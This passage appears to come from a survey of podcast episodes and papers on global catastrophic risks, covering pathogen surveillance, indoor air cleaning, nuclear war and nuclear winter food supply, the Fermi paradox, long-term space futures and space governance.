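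Better defences would be useful whoever is right, because they would also protect against natural outbreaks, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers much more likely than bioterrorism. Vaccines alone may come too late. Esvelt points out that the Omicron variant of COVID-19 infected more than a quarter of Americans within 100 days of when scientists first sequenced it.

An ordinary test detects one known pathogen, so it cannot find a new one. Metagenomic sequencing, the subject of Ajay Karpur's episode in June 2022, reads all the genetic material in a sample. Analysts can then look for fragments that become exponentially more common, because anything that causes a pandemic has to spread that way. Moorhouse compared relying on tests for known threats to fitting fire alarms only in houses that have already had a fire.

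The plan for Esvelt's project, the Nucleic Acid Observatory, was to sample airport sewage and waste from aircraft toilets, which would avoid the privacy problems of testing individual Americans. Many harmless viruses also grow exponentially for a while, so people would still have to examine the suspicious ones. Once they had identified a threat, laboratories everywhere could look for it with cheaper, targeted tests. SecureBio, a non-profit Esvelt co-founded, now runs the observatory and sequences sewage from sites across the United States. It is still far from the worldwide network he described, and sequencing enough material to catch a rare pathogen early remains expensive.

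Two other episodes covered the people and institutions involved. Tessa Alexanian, who had worked on safety for the student synthetic biology competition iGEM, and Janvi Ahuja discussed how biologists could learn to think about misuse early in their careers. In *Jassi Pannu and Joshua Monrad on Pandemic Preparedness* (2022), Pannu, a doctor, explained that preparedness plans had bipartisan support in the US but stalled over money, partly because Congress felt it had already spent so much on COVID. Monrad argued that newcomers to public health should work with its experienced staff rather than against them.

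### Cleaner air

More than 90% of respiratory infections happen indoors, according to Richard Bruns, an economist at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. In the episode *Richard Bruns on Indoor Air Quality*, he estimates what Americans would gain if poorly ventilated buildings reached a reasonable standard.

| Effect of cleaner air | Estimated value per person per year |
|---|---|
| Fewer respiratory infections | $600 to $3,000 |
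| Less fine dust and smoke in the lungs | about $750 to $1,500 |
| Better productivity | $400 to $1,500 |
| Cost of equipment, filters and electricity | about $100 at most |

The benefits add up to between $1,750 and $6,000, at least 17 times the cost. Most of this is the value of better health, which Bruns converts into money at about $500,000 for each healthy year of life. Economists get such figures from the extra pay workers accept for dangerous jobs. Even at a much lower value, the measures would still be worth paying for.

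The simplest method is filtration, in which a fan pushes air through a dense filter that traps particles and germs. The amount of air filtered matters more than the quality of the filter, so a home-made box with a strong fan and four good filters can outperform a quiet commercial purifier. As a rule of thumb, doubling the flow of clean air halves the risk of infection.

Bruns thinks reasonable improvements would cut yearly infections by about 25%, with a range of 10% to 40%, and lower the chance of a respiratory pandemic by about the same proportion. He calls the second figure a first approximation, and it depends heavily on the disease. A 25% cut would end an outbreak in which each infected person would otherwise infect 1.3 others, because it brings that number just below one. If each would infect three, the cut brings the number only to 2.25, and the disease keeps spreading. Measles, Esvelt's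 standard for a worst case, infects 15 to 18 people per case where nobody is immune. Better filters are a good investment against flu, but they would not contain a disease that contagious.

Esvelt has more hope for far-UVC, ultraviolet light with a wavelength of around 222 nanometres. It damages the genetic material of bacteria and viruses, but proteins absorb it so strongly that it hardly gets past the outermost cells of human skin and eyes. People could therefore stay in a room while lamps disinfected the air. He mentioned an early study in which hairless mice lived under the light for more than a year without extra skin cancer, and said that researchers still needed to check its effects on human eyes and damaged skin.

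Bruns was more cautious in 2023. The light reacts with chemicals in the air to produce indoor smog, and the amount could vary by a factor of ten or a hundred depending on what else was in the room. At the high end, the smog cancelled out the health benefits. He knew of no consumer product he could recommend. Lamps have since become much cheaper, and Cognitive Revolution's *Let There Be Germicidal Light* describes a $500 fixture, but few buildings use them. In Complex Systems' *Killing viruses with light, with Jacob Swett*, the founder of the non-profit Blueprint Biosecurity discusses the obstacles to adoption and the need for rigorous studies.

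Essential workers would also need better protective equipment. Esvelt thinks about a tenth of the population would have to keep food, water, power and hospitals running during a very deadly pandemic, and that these workers would stay at home unless they trusted their masks. Bruns says welding shops routinely buy helmets that supply filtered air, for about $1,400 each, but hospitals don't buy similar equipment for doctors and nurses.

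### Nuclear war

Carl Robichaud, who helps run nuclear grantmaking at Longview Philanthropy, spent much of his February 2023 interview on the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even.

Historians later learned that the danger was greater than Kennedy knew. His advisers urged him to bomb or invade Cuba, believing the Soviet missiles there were not yet ready. But Soviet troops on the island also had short-range nuclear weapons that were ready, and Robichaud believes they would have fired them at an invading army. Kennedy chose a naval blockade instead. This was also risky, because American ships dropped depth charges near a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. The captain, cut off from radio contact, thought war might have begun and wanted to fire the torpedo. A senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be aboard and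 refused.

In Hear This Idea's *Carl Robichaud on Reducing the Risks of Nuclear War*, Robichaud warns listeners about stories of nuclear close calls, because the people who tell them may have reasons to exaggerate or play down the danger. He isn't sure how good the archival evidence about Arkhipov is, and he says the same about Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. Still, in both accounts one person's judgement prevented a disaster, and Robichaud says "We should not be relying upon that".

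He also thinks an accidental launch in peacetime is very unlikely, which qualifies Ben Todd's fear that old, error-prone machines could destroy everything by accident. Robichaud worries most about errors during a conventional war between nuclear powers. Each side would attack the other's satellites, radars and communications, and leaders would have to decide quickly with little information. On this view, preventing great-power war matters more than any repair to the warning systems.

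The political outlook has worsened since the interview. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026, and Robichaud expected China to match those two arsenals within a decade or two. Moorhouse says in his introduction that the MacArthur Foundation's withdrawal had already removed about half of all philanthropic work and spending on nuclear risk, so a new donor could make an unusually large difference.

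Robichaud and Moorhouse also looked for lessons that might apply to other technologies. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which it would hand its nuclear weapons over to international control and other countries would agree not to build any. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other, and inspectors had no satellites to help check compliance. The Soviets, who were already spying on the American programme, soon built their own bomb. Robichaud thinks the plan was probably doomed, but that better verification might have given it a chance. He also concludes that it is much easier not to start an activity than to give it up, which supports Esvelt's wish to restrict the riskiest experiments early.

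Robichaud partly agrees with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley about expertise. He considers skilled people one of the main bottlenecks for both nuclear and biological weapons, since a programme needs a team with the right mix of abilities. But he expects AI to let smaller and less skilled teams do the same work, perhaps more secretly.

### Food without sunlight

Hunger could cause most of the deaths after a large nuclear war. Burning cities would send soot into the stratosphere, where no rain would wash it out, and it would block sunlight for years. The weather would turn colder and drier, and frost would shorten or eliminate growing seasons. In *Global food insecurity and famine*, Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could put 150 million tonnes of soot into the air and cut the calories from the world's crops by about 90% three to four years later.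 They estimated that more than five billion people could die after such a war, and more than two billion after a war between India and Pakistan.

Other scientists dispute how much soot would rise that high. Reisner and colleagues (2018), in *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, simulated a smaller war between India and Pakistan and found that too little soot would reach the stratosphere to cause a nuclear winter. The result depends on how much there is to burn and how intensely it burns, and no one can test that directly.

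Mike Hinge, an economist at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), explained in January 2022 how people might survive the worst case. Farmers could move hardy crops such as potatoes towards the tropics and build simple greenhouses there. People could also eat much of the grain that now feeds animals. Factories could make sugar from wood, or grow edible bacteria on natural gas. ALLFED researchers have estimated that the bacteria could meet 7% to 11% of the world's protein needs within the first year.

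Seaweed grows quickly and tolerates low light. In *Seaweed as a Resilient Food Solution After a Nuclear War*, Jehn and colleagues (2024) calculated that farms in tropical seas could produce the equivalent of 45% of humanity's food within 9 to 14 months, although part of that would be used for animal feed and fuel.

These figures show what is technically possible if factories, ports and governments still function. The famine estimates assume that countries stop trading food, but Hinge's plans need trade to continue, because the places that could still grow food would often be far from the people who needed it.

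## Space settlement and control of the long-term future

Anders Sandberg, a futurist who trained in computational neuroscience, has appeared on the podcast twice to talk about life beyond Earth. In August 2021 he discussed why nobody has found aliens, and in 2023, in front of an audience in Cambridge, he described how large and varied a human future in space could be. Guive Assadi, who appeared on the show a few months later, thinks people might survive and spread through space without ever getting to decide what their civilisation becomes.

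### The Fermi paradox

The Milky Way has more than 100 billion stars, so there should be many civilisations even if each star has only a small chance of hosting intelligent life. By most estimates, a civilisation that could travel between stars would need only about ten million years to spread through the whole galaxy. The galaxy is around a thousand times older than that, yet astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox.

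Some people suggest that we see no other civilisations because they hide or destroy themselves, but almost all of them would have to do so. If 99% of a million civilisations destroyed themselves, 10,000 would remain.

Researchers usually estimate the number of civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors: the rate at which stars form, the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets around each of those stars, the fractions of planets that develop life, intelligence and detectable technology, and the number of years a civilisation stays detectable. Most researchers enter one best guess for each factor. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that this habit creates the paradox.

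Sandberg and colleagues explain why with a simplified example. Suppose the chance that a star has a civilisation is the product of nine factors, each somewhere between 0 and 0.2. If every factor is 0.1, the best guess, that chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is less than 1 in 10^43. But 0.1 is only a guess. If each factor were 0.05, the product would be 512 times smaller and the expected number of civilisations would be 0.2. When they repeatedly drew the factors at random from their ranges, 21% of the simulated galaxies were empty. The average was still 100 civilisations, because a minority of very crowded galaxies pulled it up.

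The most uncertain factor in the real equation is how often life begins. Nobody knows what chemistry it requires, and the paper allows for rates that differ by a factor of 10^200. Life's early start on Earth is weaker evidence that life begins often than it seems. If intelligence takes billions of years to evolve, intelligent observers must live on planets where life began early, however rare those planets are.

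With these uncertainties included, the average number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy is 27 million, but the median is 0.32. Sandberg and colleagues put the chance that humanity is alone in the Milky Way at 52%. They then update this figure using different kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Alone in the Milky Way | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None yet considered | 52% | 38% |
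| No civilisations around 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within about 60 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No civilisation using most of a galaxy's starlight | 66% | 54% |
| No one has settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The last row depends on the assumption that some civilisations would spread if they could. Searches for signals have hardly changed the odds, because they have covered so little of the sky.

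In this model, the apparent absence of aliens is only weak evidence that civilisations don't last. It greatly lowers the estimate of how often life begins, because that estimate was very uncertain to start with, but it lowers the estimate of a civilisation's typical lifetime by about half at most.

The result depends on treating extremely low rates for the origin of life as plausible. Even with the most optimistic published value for every other factor, there is a 41% chance that the galaxy is otherwise empty. But if scientists found life on Mars that began independently, they could rule out most of those low rates, and the paradox would return.

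The astronomers David Kipping and Geraint Lewis reach a similar conclusion with a different argument, described in Centauri Dreams' *The Odds on an Empty Cosmos* (2024). If you drop an unknown compound into many vessels of water, you should expect it to dissolve in nearly all of them or nearly none, since it would take a coincidence for it to dissolve in half. Kipping and Lewis apply this reasoning to planets and conclude that the universe probably either is full of life or has almost none.

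### Sandberg's large futures

Sandberg has spent years writing *Grand Futures*, a book about what people could do with all the room in an empty universe. By 2023 it had reached 1,400 pages, and he thought it was about half finished. He told 80,000 Hours that he wanted to find out what limits the universe would place on a civilisation that survived.

Sandberg's method is exploratory engineering, which means designing things that nobody can build yet, using only well-understood physics, to show that they are possible. His example in Hear This Idea's *Anders Sandberg on Exploratory Engineering, Value Diversity, and Grand Futures* (2023) is a group of British enthusiasts who worked out in the late 1930s how a rocket could take someone to the Moon and back. NASA later used a very different design, but the enthusiasts were right that the trip was possible. Sandberg applies the same approach to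 moving galaxies and to Dyson spheres, vast structures around a star that collect its energy. He thinks people could build a Dyson sphere in a matter of decades.

Showing that such a future is feasible doesn't show that anybody should want it. Sandberg doubts that its value is proportional to the number of people. If someone predicted 10^100 future people and then corrected the figure to 10^90, few of us would feel that the future had become ten billion times worse. He attributes this partly to our trouble with large numbers, but he also suspects that extra happy lives eventually add less value. If so, the hosts' calculation of expected years of human history overstates what is at stake because it counts every additional year equally, though extinction would still be a very great loss.

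Moorhouse asked about filling the universe with endless copies of one good thing, which seemed to him a bad outcome. Sandberg agreed, and imagined a trillion Cotswold villages where everyone drinks tea and watches cricket. After a while, he said, you would have seen them all. He believes diversity is good in itself, even in an ecosystem with no conscious creatures that nobody ever sees.

He admits that philosophers have no good measure of diversity, which makes this view hard to turn into a theory. His best argument for it comes from the history of the universe, which began as hot plasma and later produced rocks, living things, conscious animals and intelligent ones. Each step may have brought a new kind of value, and a varied future might bring others that nobody can imagine yet. This is a good reason to explore, but it doesn't show that diversity is valuable in itself, because variety matters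 here as a way of finding other good things.

Sandberg also wants people to hedge against being wrong about ethics. One group might want to run the happiest mind ever found, perhaps a mouse discovering cheese, across whole clusters of galaxies. Others might prefer villages, or enormous minds thinking deep thoughts. Each group could take a different cluster, and the expansion of the universe would eventually carry the clusters too far apart to affect one another. But that would take tens of billions of years, and until then the groups would have to agree on who gets which cluster and keep to the agreement.

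### A future that nobody chooses

Assadi worries about what happens if they can't agree. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The definition refers to what people would have chosen beforehand, because the survivors of a long competition may well like the result. It excludes markets and elections that people set up on purpose, and it leaves open whether the future would be bad.

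Assadi uses the agricultural revolution as his model. Farming produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farmers had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming. After thousands of years, nearly everyone farmed, even though early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease. The writer Jared Diamond called the adoption of farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't a mistake, because nobody had decided on it.

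As he says on the podcast, no one from the period left a memoir explaining that they never wanted to become a farmer, though some people presumably did want to. The example shows that competition can transform the world without anyone planning it, but not that the result will be bad in the long run, since modern wealth also depends on farming.

In the episode *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Moorhouse points out that the past two centuries look very different, with most people living well above subsistence and getting richer. Assadi answers with an idea from the economist Robin Hanson, who calls the present a "dreamtime". For now, economies grow faster than populations, so people are rich enough to make choices that don't help them compete, such as banning nuclear power or having no children. But the laws of physics probably limit how efficiently anyone can do anything.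 Once technology approaches that limit, economic growth will slow, and if populations keep growing, people will eventually be poor again.

Dean Spears expects the human population to shrink, which makes the second half of this argument doubtful. Assadi mentions the theory that groups with many children, such as the Amish, will eventually outnumber everyone else, but he recommends a paper that disputes it. His stronger case is about digital minds, meaning AI systems or simulated human brains that count as minds. Anyone with enough computers could copy them, so they could multiply very quickly.

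Competition could also change what digital minds are like. Employers would make the most copies of the ones that worked hardest, and could edit out any traits that interfered with work. After many rounds of copying, these minds might care about little except work. In an extreme version, which Assadi takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, they stop being conscious because consciousness doesn't help them do their jobs.

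Since nothing travels faster than light, the first settlers to leave for space have a lead that others may never close, and the first to reach a star may be able to keep it. Settlers who spend everything on making more ships will get further than those who stop to build good lives. Over time, the people or machines at the frontier could come to want only more territory.

### What could prevent it

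According to Assadi, any one of three conditions might stop this process: a world government, strong coordination between states, or a strong advantage for defenders. If all three are missing, he thinks an evolutionary future will follow.

A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but make the world worse. It might grow out of institutions such as the United Nations, or one country might conquer the rest. The Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of the world economy from about 1% to about 15%, and a similar jump from America's or China's share today could give either country nearly all of it. But a world government would have to last far longer than a million years, which is only a small part of the time that Earth will remain habitable. Bryan Caplan objects that it could also become a tyranny, with no rivals to show its subjects a better way to live.

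Groups can coordinate without a single ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, divided their waters into numbered places, drew lots for them and moved to the next place each day. Anyone who fished in the wrong place annoyed the person whose turn it was, so the fishers could enforce the rules themselves. The global campaign against ozone-damaging chemicals also succeeded without a world government.

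Agreements about war are harder. The political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when both would be better off agreeing on the likely result in advance. One reason is that each side keeps secrets about its strength, because revealing them would weaken it. Another is that neither side can guarantee that it won't demand more later. Assadi thinks technology could help. Inspectors might be able to confirm the size of an arsenal without learning where the weapons are, and states could deposit money that they would lose if they broke a treaty.

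Assadi isn't convinced that advanced AI systems will solve the problem by showing each other their code, as some people expect. Today's AI systems are hard for anyone to interpret, and even ordinary code can deceive experts. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote software that appeared to check whether an object was a real nuclear warhead but secretly let fakes pass. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material.

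*The choice transition*, an essay on the EA Forum, treats the barriers to steering the world's long-run course as a matter of degree. Its examples of deliberate human achievements include the Moon landings and the eradication of smallpox. Smallpox was an unusually easy case, though, because no country gained much from letting it spread.

The third condition, defensive advantage, is the weakest part of the argument. Assadi's example is the people of the Andaman Islands, some of whom still live by hunting and gathering because for most of history farmers couldn't reach them. If every group in space were that safe, each could live as it liked. But nobody knows whether defenders would have the advantage there, and Assadi has no strong view. Defenders could see an attack coming from far away, and a missile might take months to arrive. But a small, fast projectile can do enormous damage to a planet,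 and the victim may not know whom to retaliate against.

Moorhouse raised a deeper problem. Even if violence were impossible and whoever reached a star first kept it for ever, those most obsessed with grabbing stars would still end up with most of them. Being able to defend what is already owned does nothing to slow a race for unclaimed stars.

Assadi's answer comes from the researcher Carl Shulman, who argues that a group with better goals could join the race, grab as much as anyone else and pursue those goals once it was safe. This would work well for robotic probes, which could carry their makers' instructions with almost no loss of speed, but less well for human settlers, who need homes and company along the way. It also requires groups to start with good goals and keep them throughout the race.

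Assadi uses his three conditions to calculate a minimum chance of an evolutionary future. He multiplies the chance of no world government by the chance of no strong coordination if there is no world government, and by the chance of no defensive advantage if there is neither a world government nor strong coordination. For example, probabilities of 50%, 50% and 40% give 10%, which is about Assadi's own estimate. The estimate assumes that humanity survives and keeps control of its AI systems.

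The figure is a minimum because a world government might exist and still fail to control competition. But it also assumes that an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions are missing. Countries have kept many uncompetitive customs for centuries without any of these conditions, so competition may sometimes be too weak to decide everything. Someone who thinks an evolutionary future would follow only half the time should lower the minimum to 5%.

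Assadi guesses that such a future would be better than nothing. Hanson expects it to be good, while Scott Alexander expects it to be terrible. Even a future that was better than nothing could be an existential catastrophe if it fell far enough short of what people might have achieved. Assadi favours work on coordination, which would also make war less likely, over trying to create a world government. He also sees a problem with trying to prevent an evolutionary future, because people who believe more strongly that competition shapes history should have less confidence that their own efforts can change it.

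### Moorhouse's case for space governance

Assadi says a world government could assign property in space, so that the territory doesn't simply go to whoever sacrifices the most to get it. Treaties might achieve some of the same things. Moorhouse (2022) makes both a near-term and a long-term case for starting on them now, in *Space governance*, a profile for 80,000 Hours rather than an episode of his own podcast.

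The near-term case is about weapons and debris. Arms control and diplomacy in space could make war between great powers less likely. Carl Robichaud was also most worried about a war of that kind, with attacks on satellites. Debris is a danger even in peacetime. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, creating more than 1,500 pieces large enough to track. Fragments in orbit move at several kilometres a second, and each collision produces more.

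The long-term case for working on space governance is that almost all of humanity's future could take place beyond Earth. If so, rules about who may settle where and how people share resources could affect most of the people who will ever live. Moorhouse thinks the problem is unusually tractable now, because private companies are taking more interest in space while international regulation lags.

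The main space law is still the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 110 countries have joined, including the United States, Russia and China. It prohibits nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on the Moon, forbids countries to claim territory in space, and makes them responsible for what their companies do there. But it doesn't ban conventional weapons in orbit or missiles that destroy satellites. It also leaves unclear whether a company that mines the Moon owns what it extracts, and it has no rules for how a permanent settlement should govern itself.

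Some governments have answered the mining question on their own. The United States passed a law in 2015 that lets its citizens own the resources they extract, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar ones. About 60 countries, but not China or Russia, have signed the Artemis Accords, a US-led set of non-binding principles under which extracting resources is not in itself a territorial claim. A United Nations working group is due to finish its own recommended principles in 2027.

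Progress on restricting weapons in space has been poor. In April 2024 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, after American officials said that Russia was developing such a weapon.

Early rules might last because they are hard to replace. Diplomats wrote the Outer Space Treaty before anyone had walked on the Moon, and nearly sixty years later states have not agreed on a successor. Companies and countries that benefit from the first rules will also defend them. But early rules can fail. The Moon Agreement of 1979 treated lunar resources as the common heritage of mankind, and none of the three leading space powers joined it. Saudi Arabia withdrew in 2024, leaving 17 members. Any country can leave the Outer Space Treaty with a year's notice. Rules would also be much harder to enforce in a settlement around another star than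 at a mine on the Moon.

The profile acknowledges that it is much less clear how to make an important difference here than in 80,000 Hours' top areas. Acting too soon is also a risk, since people who know very little about settlement could lock in bad rules. Moorhouse's approach partly allows for this, because one of its aims is to avoid premature decisions, which might mean discouraging permanent claims until people understand more. Arms control would also be useful now even if nobody ever settled another planet.

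In 2022 he expected advanced AI to create difficulties and opportunities for space governance. His later work for Forethought gives AI a much larger role. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from March 2025, he and William MacAskill argue that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, and they include space governance among the challenges that would then arrive in quick succession. This makes work on space governance look less premature, because large-scale settlement might come much sooner. It also makes detailed rules riskier, since today's diplomats would be writing them for technology they can't foresee.

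He returned to the near term in December 2025 with *Space Debris and Launch Denial*, which considers whether debris could help one actor keep others out of space. Debris would probably threaten satellites more than settlement, because a satellite that spends years in a crowded orbit is in much more danger than a ship that passes through it in minutes.

In June 2026, 80,000 Hours placed space governance among its "emerging priorities" rather than with core problems such as engineered pandemics and great power conflict.
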